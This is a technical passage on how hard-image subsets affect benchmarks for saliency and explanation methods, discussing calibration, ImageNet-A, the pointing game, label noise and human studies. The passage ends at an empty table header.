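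Selecting images by a noisy score has already misled researchers about a prominent benchmark. Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, to be as hard as the original ImageNet test set. They matched the two on selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that an image shows its labelled class. Classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

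Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of this gap to the matching. Recht and colleagues had estimated selection frequencies from about ten annotators per image, and their pool of candidate images from the web was probably of lower quality than ImageNet. A high measured frequency for a candidate was therefore likely to be partly luck. In the original measurements, ImageNet-v2 had a slightly higher average selection frequency than ImageNet (73% against 71%), but when Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 annotators per image, it had a lower one (80.7% against 85.2%). They attribute the rise in both figures to changes such as better screening of annotators. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

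They also give a simple model of how the number of annotators $n$ affects the result. The selected images are a mixture of the intended distribution and the distribution of the candidate pool, and the pool's share of the mixture is

$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. If both are 2, the share is 29% with ten annotators and 9% with 40. It never reaches zero, so more measurements reduce the bias without removing it.

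### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a classifier that should be correct on 60% of the images to which it assigns 60% confidence. In symbols, for every level of confidence $c$,

$$P\big(\hat y=y \,\big|\, p_{(1)}=c\big)=c$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true one and $p_{(1)}$ the highest probability. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its confidence suggests.

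A classifier can become overconfident without changing its predictions. The logits of 4, 2 and 0 for "boat", "aeroplane" and "horse" gave a confidence of 0.867. Doubling every logit would leave the prediction as "boat" but raise the confidence to 0.982. A benchmark that defines hard images as those with confidence below 0.9 would then no longer count this image as hard. Choosing the least confident 10% of images instead of using a fixed cut-off avoids most of this problem, provided the overconfidence is about the same for all images.

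Uneven overconfidence is more serious. Suppose that a test set has 800 daytime photographs and 200 night photographs (the numbers are invented):

| | Daytime | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 800 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Mistakes | 40 | 80 |
| Confidence of a calibrated classifier | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Confidence of an overconfident classifier | 0.95 | 0.96 |

If the benchmark keeps the 200 images with the lowest confidence, it keeps all the night photographs when it uses the calibrated classifier. When it uses the overconfident one, it keeps only daytime photographs, so the "hard" subset contains none of the images that account for two thirds of the mistakes. Over the whole test set, the overconfident classifier's average confidence is 0.952 and its accuracy is 88%. This gap is a sign of overconfidence, but it doesn't show which images are affected. To find them, the designer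 has to compare confidence with accuracy separately for different kinds of image.

Good calibration isn't enough either. A classifier that is right on 80% of images and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot rank the images. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also test the ranking with a curve. They sort the images by confidence and compute the accuracy on the most confident 10%, then on larger and larger shares up to the whole set. If low confidence identifies the images that the classifier gets wrong, accuracy starts high and falls as less confident predictions are included. If confidence is constant, the curve is flat.

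### Agreement with other models

The images that are hard for a calibrated classifier may differ from those that are hard for other models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares signals from a single model with the error rate of a reference population. The study is about language models, so it is only indirect evidence for image classifiers.

The main experiment used eight language models and 500 mathematics problems from each of two collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. For each model in turn, the researchers defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven that got it wrong. They then computed the rank correlation between this difficulty and several signals from the model itself:

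| Signal | E2H-AMC, all problems | HARP, all problems | E2H-AMC, correct answers only | HARP, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.423 |
| Variety of answers in repeated samples | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.398 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.481 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

Mean token entropy, the weakest signal in the table, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or parts of words), averaged over the solution. Inconsistency across rewordings did much better. Bao and colleagues measured it by giving the model seven versions of each problem with the same meaning and counting how many pairs of answers differed. The last two columns cover only problems that the model solved, so the better signals must carry some information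 about difficulty beyond whether the model was right.

A difficulty signal can match how hard a problem is for other models and still miss a mistake by the model itself. Qwen3-8B got one HARP problem wrong that the other seven models solved, but answered all seven rewordings correctly. Its inconsistency was therefore zero, which fits how easy the problem was for the other models but does not reveal Qwen3-8B's mistake.

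Difficulty rankings also depend on which models are in the reference population. When Bao and colleagues divided the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' rankings correlated at 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only 0.519 on HARP. On HARP, inconsistency across rewordings therefore correlated with the other models' difficulty rankings about as well as the two groups' rankings correlated with each other. On both benchmarks, the models' error rates correlated even less with human-derived difficulty, at 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC.

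An image classifier's confidence, like token entropy, is calculated from the model's output probabilities. It may measure difficulty better, since token entropy also reflects uncertainty about wording. The image equivalent of rewording would be to crop, flip or brighten the picture slightly and check whether the predicted class changes. The study gives a reason to try this, though it didn't test it.

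Kwok and colleagues provide some evidence from images. Their score for how much the members of an ensemble of networks agree on an image had the lowest correlations with the other scores, but these were still above 0.6. However, most of the scores were averages over 40 runs, so the confidence of a single network could have a much lower correlation.

### Hard images and wrong labels

An image may also rank as hard because its label is wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test images have wrong labels. A good classifier predicts what each of these images shows and gives the wrong label a low probability, so the loss is high. If all 200 are among the 1,000 images with the highest loss, the share of wrong labels rises from 2% in the test set to 20% in the hard subset. For these images, a map for the labelled class explains the score of a class that isn't in the picture. Ranking images by confidence in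 the predicted class avoids this problem because it doesn't use the test label.

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, tested whether common measures can tell hard training images from mislabelled ones. They used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and gave groups of classes five levels of hardness and five levels of label error, in all 25 combinations. They made classes harder in three ways, each in a separate version of the dataset:

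- giving the class fewer images;
- making its images more varied;
- shifting its images towards the boundary with another class, as estimated by a strong classifier.

For the label errors, they replaced up to 40% of the labels in a class with random ones.

Loss rose and confidence fell both when the images became harder and when the labels became worse, so neither measure could be used to tell the two causes apart. The same was true of several measures calculated over the whole of training, including accumulated loss and average margin.

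The measure that did separate them was the distance between an image's features and the average features of its labelled class:

$$\text{SCD}(x)=\lVert g(x)-\mu_y\rVert_2$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of features that the network passes to its last layer, and $\mu_y$ is the mean of these lists over all images labelled $y$. Forouzesh and Thiran compute this static centroid distance (SCD) midway through training, when the network first classifies half of the training images correctly. The distance grew with the share of wrong labels but not with hardness. Their explanation is that the features of hard images in a class move closer together during training, while those of a mislabelled image may not, because it looks unlike the rest of its class.

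In one test of SCD, researchers combined it with accuracy over the course of training to filter two datasets with real labelling mistakes. Networks trained on the remaining images did better than networks trained on images filtered in other ways. This supports SCD only indirectly, because nobody knew which labels were wrong.

Wrong labels may also be harder to detect in practice than in the controlled experiment. A random wrong label usually names a class that looks different, whereas people tend to confuse similar classes. For example, a husky labelled as a malamute might lie close to the average malamute. The study is about cleaning training data, so someone who selects test images should treat a large distance as a reason to inspect the image, not as proof of a wrong label. Inspecting a hard subset of 1,000 images is feasible even when checking the whole test set is not.

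### ImageNet-A, a test set built from one model's errors

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs, out of images that a particular type of network gets wrong. They proceeded as follows:

1. They downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, relying on users' labels and tags.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each image. They discarded the image if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
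3. They kept at most 15 images of each confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, so that the errors would be varied.
4. They chose clear, valid images of a single class by hand.

For ImageNet-A, the researchers began with 81,413 dragonfly images. They kept the 8,925 that the networks got wrong, cut these to 1,452 by limiting repeated confusions, and chose 80 by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, so wrong labels can't account for most of its difficulty.

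The errors are also highly repeatable. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified only 2.17% of the images correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. If chance variation in training had caused most of the original errors, the new network would have avoided many of them. The strict filter (two networks, ten crops and the 15% limit) probably explains why there was so little regression to the mean.

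Agreement with other models is more contentious. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models and found that results on ImageNet-A, a test set filtered by a model's errors, bend sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Models less accurate than that on ImageNet did little better than chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On test sets not filtered this way, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly. Taori and colleagues argue that such filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a specific class of existing models. They cite the language test Swag, on which the best model scored 59% at publication and a new model, BERT, scored 86% two months later.

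A test set made up of one model's errors should lower the scores of similar models most. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this on four language tasks with 18 models. Their filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removes the test questions that these classifiers usually answer correctly. When the tested model and the filter shared a pretrained base, no model rose in the ranking and nearly every model fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall.

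The choice of filter also changed the rankings when the tested model had a different base. This may be partly noise. On one task most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45% with the strongest filter, and a few answers can change the order when scores are this close. Stronger filters also selected more questions on which the human annotators had disagreed.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their images are hard for networks that played no part in the filtering:

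| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| VGG-16 | 2.63% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (a vision transformer) | 28.2% |

They conclude that these networks share weaknesses. They also note that their procedure keeps only the hardest images, while the filters common in language research remove only the easiest questions. The results of Phang and colleagues may therefore not fully apply.

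The table supports part of this reply. AlexNet, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 all score within half a percentage point of the new ResNet-50, and even DeiT-base is far below the 90% that ordinary classifiers usually reach on normal pictures of these classes. But difficulty varies greatly between networks, and the table can't show how much of that variation is due to resemblance to ResNet-50, because the networks at the bottom of the table, which resemble it least, are also more accurate in general. VGG-16 scores slightly higher than ResNet-50 although it is the weaker classifier on normal pictures, as one would expect if the filter penalised ResNet-50, but the difference is only about 35 images out of 7,500.

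Some of ImageNet-A's difficulty may simply come from small objects. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that convolutional networks did worse than a DeiT transformer on ImageNet-A at the usual input size, and that larger inputs narrowed the gap considerably. The paper conjectures that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than those in standard ImageNet pictures. Object size is a property of the picture, so this part of the difficulty would not depend on which network was used to filter the images.

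The same 7,500 images make a different test for each classifier. About 98% of the maps for ResNet-50's predicted class explain a wrong prediction, compared with less than three quarters for DeiT-base. If the quality of the maps differs between the two classifiers, the difference in their error rates alone could be the reason.

Phang and colleagues recommend against measuring the difficulty of a filtered test set with the model that did the filtering. They also suggest filtering with several different models, which should reduce the penalty for any one of them. This would take more computation and would not solve the problem of contested labels, which they found with every filter.

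## What changes when only hard images are tested

There are two common reasons for testing explanation methods on hard images. First, every method may score well on easy images. If a dog fills most of the picture, a map can highlight the dog without identifying anything about the class. Second, people most want explanations where the classifier may fail. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, mention networks that malfunction in high-stakes settings such as autonomous driving.

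The first reason requires images on which good and bad maps get clearly different scores, and the second requires images that the classifier is unsure about or gets wrong. The best-known hard subset suits only the first purpose. Some benchmarks keep only the images on which the classifier is most confident, which is the opposite of what the second requires.

### The difficult subset of the pointing game

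Zhang and colleagues considered the pointing game trivial for images with one large, dominant object. They therefore also reported scores on a difficult subset. An image belongs to the subset for a given category if it meets two conditions:

- the boxes or outlines of that category cover less than a quarter of the image in total;
- at least one other category is present.

The same photograph can be difficult for one category and not for another. For example, a photograph of a small dog on a sofa that fills the frame is difficult for "dog" but not for "sofa".

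The table gives the results for GoogLeNet on VOC 2007, in percent. The last two columns show each method's lead over a control map that always points at the centre of the image.

| Method | All images | Difficult subset | Lead over centre, all | Lead over centre, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | – | – |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
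| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 9.8 | 18.8 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 11.3 | 19.3 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 15.6 | 29.7 |

Every score fell on the difficult images, but the centre point's fell the most, by 26.9 points, so the filter removes much of the reward for pointing at the middle. The gap between the best and worst explanation methods also grew, from 12.3 points to 22.9. On CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet, Excitation Backprop led deconvolution by only 0.6 points on all images (73.7% to 73.1%) but by 7.0 on the difficult ones (52.9% to 45.9%). For the pointing game, these results support the first reason for using a hard subset.

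The columns understate the contrast between easy and hard images, because the full set includes the difficult ones. Suppose that 30% of the cases in every category were difficult (an invented share). The centre point would then score

$$\frac{69.5-0.3\times 42.6}{0.7}=81.0\%$$

on the remaining images, and Contrastive Excitation Backprop would score 90.6%. Its lead over the centre point would be 9.6 points on the easier images and 29.7 on the difficult ones.

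Testing only difficult images matters less on COCO, where many images contain several categories. The centre point scores only 27.7% on all images and 19.4% on the difficult ones. Contrastive Excitation Backprop's lead over the centre point grows only from 26.1 to 28.9 points.

Pointing at the centre of the image keeps some of its advantage even on the difficult subset of VOC 2007. It succeeds in 42.6% of cases, whereas a randomly chosen pixel would land inside the boxes less than a quarter of the time. Part of the difference comes from the 15-pixel tolerance around each object, which helps small objects most. A box of 50 by 50 pixels becomes a target of 80 by 80, or 2.6 times the area, while the area of a 200 by 200 box grows by only a third.

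### Telling one class from another

The filter's second condition keeps only images that also contain an object other than the target. A map that highlights every conspicuous object can succeed when the target is the only one, but it will often miss the target when there are two.

Comparing two versions of Excitation Backprop gives the clearest evidence that the difficult subset tests whether a method can tell the target class from others in the image. On GoogLeNet, subtracting the evidence against the class raised the method's score by 5.8 points on all VOC images and by 11.9 on the difficult ones. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same subtraction to deconvolution, its score on the difficult subset rose from 49.4% to 67.7%. CAM stayed at 61.9%, because subtracting the negative of its map doesn't move the most salient point.

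In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) measured class sensitivity by correlating each method's map for the most probable class with its map for the least probable class, using VGG-16 and 1,000 ImageNet images. The correlation was close to 1 for Excitation Backprop and Guided Backprop, so their maps hardly depended on the target class. It was closest to zero for contrastive Excitation Backprop.

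In the pointing game on VGG-16, the methods with the least class-sensitive maps also lost more accuracy on the difficult subset. Guided Backprop fell by 22.8 points and Excitation Backprop by 19.7, compared with 15.1 for contrastive Excitation Backprop and 12.6 for Grad-CAM.

However, Grad-CAM's result depends on the layer. On ResNet-50, it scored below the centre point at most layers and did well only at the last convolutional layer. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so it can locate the class only from the feature maps. Feature maps in earlier layers may respond to dogs and cats alike.

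Improvements can also be easier to see on the difficult subset than on the full set. For a method that multiplies gradients by activations, combining maps from several layers raised the VGG-16 score from 86.4% to 86.9% on all images, but from 74.5% to 77.4% on the difficult ones. Some of this gain may be luck, since these are the best results from several ways of weighting the layers, and a different weighting might do best on new images.

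### Does the order of the methods change?

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) repeated the pointing game with newer methods. The table gives the scores on VOC 2007, in percent.

| Method | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 42.4 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
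| Deconvolution | 67.5 | 44.2 | 68.6 | 44.7 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 56.9 | 72.3 | 56.8 |
| Guided Backprop | 75.9 | 53.0 | 77.2 | 59.4 |
| Excitation Backprop | 77.1 | 56.6 | 84.4 | 70.8 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 79.9 | 66.5 | 90.7 | 82.1 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 75.1 | 86.4 | 78.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 90.4 | 82.3 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 88.0 | 76.1 | 88.9 | 78.7 |

On COCO, no method overtakes another when only difficult images are tested. Grad-CAM leads on both sets with VGG-16 (54.2% on all images and 49.0% on the difficult ones), and Contrastive Excitation Backprop leads on both with ResNet-50 (58.5% and 53.6%). On VOC 2007, several methods with adjacent ranks swap order. With ResNet-50, Contrastive Excitation Backprop leads Grad-CAM by 0.3 points on all images and trails it by 0.2 on the difficult ones. Differences this small are weak evidence for either order. The change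 is larger for Extremal Perturbation, which leads RISE by 2.5 points on all images and trails it by 0.1 on the difficult ones.

With both networks, deconvolution scores lower than always choosing the image centre on the full VOC set, but higher on the difficult images. Its maps therefore contain some information about where the object is, though not much. The full-set result alone would suggest that they are worse than ignoring the image.

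Differences in implementation can matter more than the choice of subset. On VOC 2007 with VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues reported 75.5% for deconvolution on all images and 52.8% on the hard subset. Both figures are about eight points higher than those of Fong and colleagues, who used the original networks converted to new software. Zhang and colleagues used an improved variant of the method and blurred its maps, which may explain the gap.

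### Small objects and uncertain classifiers

Both conditions for the difficult subset come from the annotations, so the subset is the same for every classifier. This avoids the self-reference problem, but does not measure which images are hard for the tested classifier. For example, a network may recognise a small dog with high confidence and miss a large one in an odd pose.

Zhang and colleagues trained their networks to score each class separately, since an image could contain several classes. A second object therefore need not lower the confidence in the first. With softmax, the class probabilities sum to one, so a sofa in a picture of a dog can lower the probability for "dog".

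When Qi and colleagues ran the pointing game on 2,000 images each from COCO and VOC 2007, they noticed that VGG-16 gave very small scores to some of the annotated classes. These low scores greatly affected two methods that search for a mask by optimisation, including their own, I-GOS, but did not seem to affect RISE.

A benchmark could separate the two kinds of difficulty by dividing its cases into four groups by object size (small or large) and classifier confidence (high or low). If a method does badly only on small objects, its maps may be too coarse. If it does badly whenever confidence is low, object size isn't the main problem.

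### Benchmarks that keep only confident predictions

The grid benchmarks select images by confidence, but in the other direction, keeping only the most confident predictions. The threshold of 0.99 that Rao and colleagues applied means, by the softmax formula, that the logit of the predicted class was at least

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}=4.6$$

above that of every other class.

In the ordinary grid, the filter makes salience outside the correct cell more likely to be a mistake. A confidently classified picture of a cat, for example, should contain strong evidence for "cat" and little for the classes in the other three cells.

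The results cover only the easiest images, so they don't show how the methods perform on photographs that the network classifies with, for example, 0.6 confidence. A method could do well on the grids and still fail on the images that users want explained. Rao and colleagues also selected images separately for each network, so differences between the networks' results may come partly from the different photographs.

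These results also limit the first argument for hard subsets. Grad-CAM did badly on DiFull even with images that the classifier labeled with high confidence, so a demanding test can reveal differences between methods without hard images.

DiFull could work without the filter because disconnected pixels cannot affect the output at any confidence level. Researchers could therefore run it separately on photographs classified with high, medium and low confidence. However, the score's denominator is the total positive salience, which may be close to zero when the network detects almost no evidence for the class. The benchmark would have to report such cases separately.

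### Low confidence and the scores

**Deletion** scores differ less between good and bad maps when the starting confidence is low. Suppose that on an image with a starting confidence of 0.90, a good map gives an area under the deletion curve of 0.10 and a bad one gives 0.60. If the starting confidence is 0.05 and the curves have the same shapes, the areas are 0.006 and 0.033. The difference shrinks from 0.50 to 0.028, so one confident image counts as much as 18 uncertain ones unless the benchmark divides each area by the starting confidence.

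**Insertion** suffers from the same compression.

**Average Increase** tends to improve on hard images. If the classifier's confidence starts at 0.99, masking the background can add at most 0.01. If it starts at 0.40, masking can add up to 0.60, so the percentage of images with an increase may rise even if the maps are no better.

Competition between classes adds another complication. Take the photograph of a boat in front of a seaplane, with probabilities of 0.48 for "boat", 0.42 for "aeroplane" and 0.10 for "horse". If the benchmark removes the seaplane and this lowers the "aeroplane" logit to the level of "horse", the probability of "boat" becomes

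$$\frac{0.48}{0.48+0.10+0.10}=0.71$$

The confidence rises even though the evidence for the boat is unchanged. On an image that starts at 0.95, the same effect can add at most 0.05. Qi and colleagues describe the corresponding effect in insertion, where restoring a region with features of another class can temporarily lower the target class's probability.

Artefacts from replacing pixels also change the classifier's confidence more when it is undecided. With two classes, a small change in the gap between the logits changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. If an artefact narrows the gap by 0.2, confidence falls from 0.50 to 0.45 on an undecided image, but only from 0.990 to 0.988 on a confident one. A benchmark that uses only uncertain images is therefore more sensitive to a poor choice of replacement value.

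The explanation method may fail too. Qi and colleagues observed that optimisation-based methods usually don't work well when the classifier's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. In the one image they use as an example, the insertion curve for I-GOS hardly changed until almost every pixel had been restored. This is an observation from their experiments, not a controlled comparison, but it makes sense for a method that searches for pixels whose removal lowers the class score, because a score already near its minimum can't fall much further.

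### Maps near a decision boundary

A decision boundary separates the images that a classifier assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. A tiny change to an image near the boundary can change the predicted class, and with it the class that the map explains. The maps of two nearly identical images may then differ completely, even if the method explains each prediction faithfully.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) show how easily random noise can change the predicted class of an image. When they added uniform noise between -0.05 and 0.05 to an image, the classifier misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%, although the copies still looked similar to the original.

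They also compared robustness scores, which measure how much an explanation changes under small changes to the image. For each of three datasets, they trained an accurate network and a poor one. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. Integrated Gradients was the least robust method on the accurate network but the fourth most robust on the poor one, according to an existing score called sensitivity. That score compares only images with the same predicted class, so changes in predicted class cannot fully explain the difference in ranking.

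Their alternative score compares the explanation map for an image with the maps for artificial variants of that image. The network must put each variant in the same class as the original, and the logit of that class must stay within a set distance of its original value. The score ranked the methods in the same order on the accurate network and the poor one.

These results don't show that maps become unstable when confidence is low. Kiourti and colleagues varied the quality of the network and did not sort images by confidence or distance from a boundary. Their score doesn't hold confidence fixed either, because they allowed the logit to differ by up to 5. With two classes, lowering the winning logit by 5 can reduce the confidence from 0.993 to 0.5.

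A direct test would group images by the classifier's confidence, add the same small amount of noise to all of them and compare the explanation maps before and after. The target class should stay the same even if the prediction changes. Otherwise, a difference between the maps could come from the change of class rather than from an unstable explanation.

### Leaving out the classifier's mistakes

Some evaluations keep only the cases that the model gets right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, analyse this choice for language models, and the algebra applies equally to images. Let $q$ be the score of a map, with higher being better, and let $C$ be 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

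$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid C=1]-\mathbb{E}[q]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

Keeping only correctly classified images raises a method's average score whenever its maps score better on those images than on the rest. If a classifier is right on 80% of the images, and a method scores 0.70 on those and 0.40 on the rest, the average over all images is 0.64, so reporting only the correct predictions adds 0.06. In Pan and Pan's main experiment, which used arithmetic problems, the gap was 7.4 percentage points.

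A comparison of two methods, P and Q, changes only if their scores respond differently to the classifier's mistakes. The filter changes P's lead over Q by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q_P-q_Q,\;C)}{P(C=1)}$$

If both methods score 0.30 lower on misclassified images, filtering out those images raises both averages by the same amount and the lead stays the same. If only Q does well on misclassified images, the filtered averages don't show that advantage.

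### Explaining a misclassified image

When a benchmark includes images that the classifier gets wrong, the map can be for either the predicted class or the true class. This choice affects the scores regardless of the quality of the maps. For the boat on a trailer, the deletion curve starts at 0.90 for "aeroplane" and at 0.06 for "boat". A pointing game needs an annotated object of the class being explained. If the picture contains no aeroplane, the game can test only the map for "boat", which isn't the class that the user sees.

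Some explanation methods can explain only a class that the classifier has assigned. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, look for a small change to the image that would make the classifier drop such a class. On the trailer picture, this method can explain "aeroplane" but not the true class, "boat", because the classifier never assigned it. A benchmark that requires maps for the true class would have to adapt the method or leave it out.

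In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people misclassified animal photographs, each with a map for the true class and a map for the predicted class. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the maps justified the misclassification. Each survey had about 20 to 25 respondents, who knew about machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

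The average ratings of the nine methods ranged only from 3.11 for Integrated Gradients to 3.38 for Gradient SHAP. The standard deviations were all above 1, so the study gives little reason to prefer one method to another on misclassified images.

A high rating also doesn't show that people can tell the two maps apart. FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers, had the second-highest rating, 3.36. In a separate experiment, participants saw maps for four classes and tried to pick the one for the true class. They succeeded 23.7% of the time with FullGrad, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing, and 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM. The ratings measure whether an explanation of a mistake seems plausible, and a map can seem plausible without being specific to either class.

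### Strong background cues in Hard ImageNet

Hard ImageNet contains images from classes with strong background cues, along with masks that outline the objects. These images are hard in a different way, because the classifier may be right and highly confident for a reason that would fail elsewhere. A network that recognises skis by the snow and the poles does well on ski slopes but may miss a pair of skis in a garage. Selecting only low-confidence images could discard those where the network relies most on such cues.

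The masks make it possible to measure how much of a map's salience falls on the object. As in other annotation tests, a low score alone is ambiguous, because the map may be wrong or the classifier may have relied on the background. This ambiguity is likely to matter often for classes with strong background cues.

But the masks also allow a check on the classifier. The benchmark can cover the object, run the classifier again and compare the result with the map:

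| | Map mostly on the object | Map mostly on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls sharply | The map fits the result | The map seems to miss something the classifier needed |
| Confidence stays high | The map highlights something the classifier could do without | The map fits the result |

A map in the bottom left cell may still be faithful. A classifier may use both the skis and the snow but need only one of them, so covering the skis changes little even though they contributed. Covering the snow instead would help to detect this.

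Painting over the skis exactly along the mask would leave two long thin shapes visible. Covering a rectangle around the skis reveals less about their shape, though it also removes some background.

### When the better method depends on the subset

Suppose method P averages 0.90 on easy images and 0.50 on hard ones, while method Q averages 0.84 and 0.58 (invented scores; higher is better). P is ahead by 0.06 on the easy images and behind by 0.08 on the hard ones. As with methods A and B earlier, the overall ranking depends on the share of hard images. Here, Q overtakes P when that share exceeds 0.06/(0.06 + 0.08), or about 43%.

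| Share of hard images | P | Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.840 | P |
| 20% | 0.820 | 0.788 | P |
| 43% | 0.729 | 0.729 | Tie |
| 60% | 0.660 | 0.684 | Q |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.580 | Q |

P will rank above Q on a benchmark that keeps only easy images, and the order will reverse on one that keeps only hard images. Each ranking is correct for the images tested. If 20% of a user's images are hard, P has the better average, though Q may still be the better choice if the user looks at explanations only when the classifier's confidence is low.

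The same calculation shows that an unreliable difficulty measure can reverse the ranking. If, because of regression to the mean, only 80% of the images in a supposedly hard subset are really hard, Q's lead falls from 0.080 to 0.052. If only 40% are hard, P scores 0.740 and Q scores 0.736, even though Q is better on hard images.

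## Easy, medium and hard images in tests with people

Automatic scores don't measure whether a saliency map helps people. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with human participants, using images at three levels of difficulty. The study defined the levels by the classifier's confidence, which participants could see, and this affects what the results mean.

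### The task and the images

The classifier was a ResNet-34 that labels 73.31% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Participants saw a photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of explanation:

- a Grad-CAM map;
- an Extremal Perturbation map;
- a map from PoolNet, a separate network that highlights the most conspicuous object in any picture, which serves as a control map because it ignores the classifier;
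- the three training images of the predicted class that most resembled the photograph in the classifier's internal representation.

The researchers also tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps looked too noisy to be useful. The results therefore cover only maps that are fairly easy to read.

The main study had 320 lay participants, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. Each participant judged 30 test images. For each dataset the researchers used 150 adversarial images, altered slightly so that the classifier got them wrong, and 300 natural ones. They chose the natural images by the classifier's confidence in its label:

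| Level | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 or more | below 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Hard | below 0.3 | 0.8 or more |

Each of the six cells had 50 images, so half of the labels at every level were wrong.

### What the difficulty rule builds in

Nguyen and colleagues describe an image as easy for humans if the classifier's confidence points to the right answer, and hard if the confidence is misleading. They assign these levels without using any human answers.

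The study also has a baseline without people, which accepts a label if the confidence is at least 0.55 and rejects it otherwise. Because of how the paper defines easy and hard images, this baseline accepts every correct label and rejects every wrong one on easy images, scoring 100%. It does the reverse on hard images and scores 0%. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.8 would give the same two scores.

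People who rely on the displayed confidence will therefore do well on easy images and badly on hard ones, even if the pictures themselves are equally difficult. Suppose that participants follow the confidence on a share $\lambda$ of the images, and otherwise judge the picture itself with accuracy $a$. Their expected accuracies are

$$\text{easy: } \lambda+(1-\lambda)a \qquad\qquad \text{hard: } (1-\lambda)a$$

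The difference in accuracy between easy and hard images is $\lambda$. Participants who saw only the confidence scored 85.44% on easy ImageNet images and 59.59% on hard ones, which gives $\lambda=0.26$ and $a=0.80$. Following the confidence on about a quarter of the images would explain the whole gap. The true share is probably lower, because many of the hard images were also difficult for people to classify. According to the paper, they often show partly hidden objects, unusual examples of common things, or scenes that fit several labels.

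The rule differs from both of the usual measures based on confidence. It rates confident mistakes as hard, which confidence in the predicted class does not, and it rates mistakes made with low confidence as easy, which confidence in the true class does not.

All the groups saw the classifier's confidence, so comparisons between explanations at the same difficulty level are still fair. But the study can't separate the effect of difficult images from the effect of misleading confidence. That would require more groups to judge the same images without seeing the confidence.

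### Accuracy by level

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements on natural ImageNet images.

| Shown in addition to the confidence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
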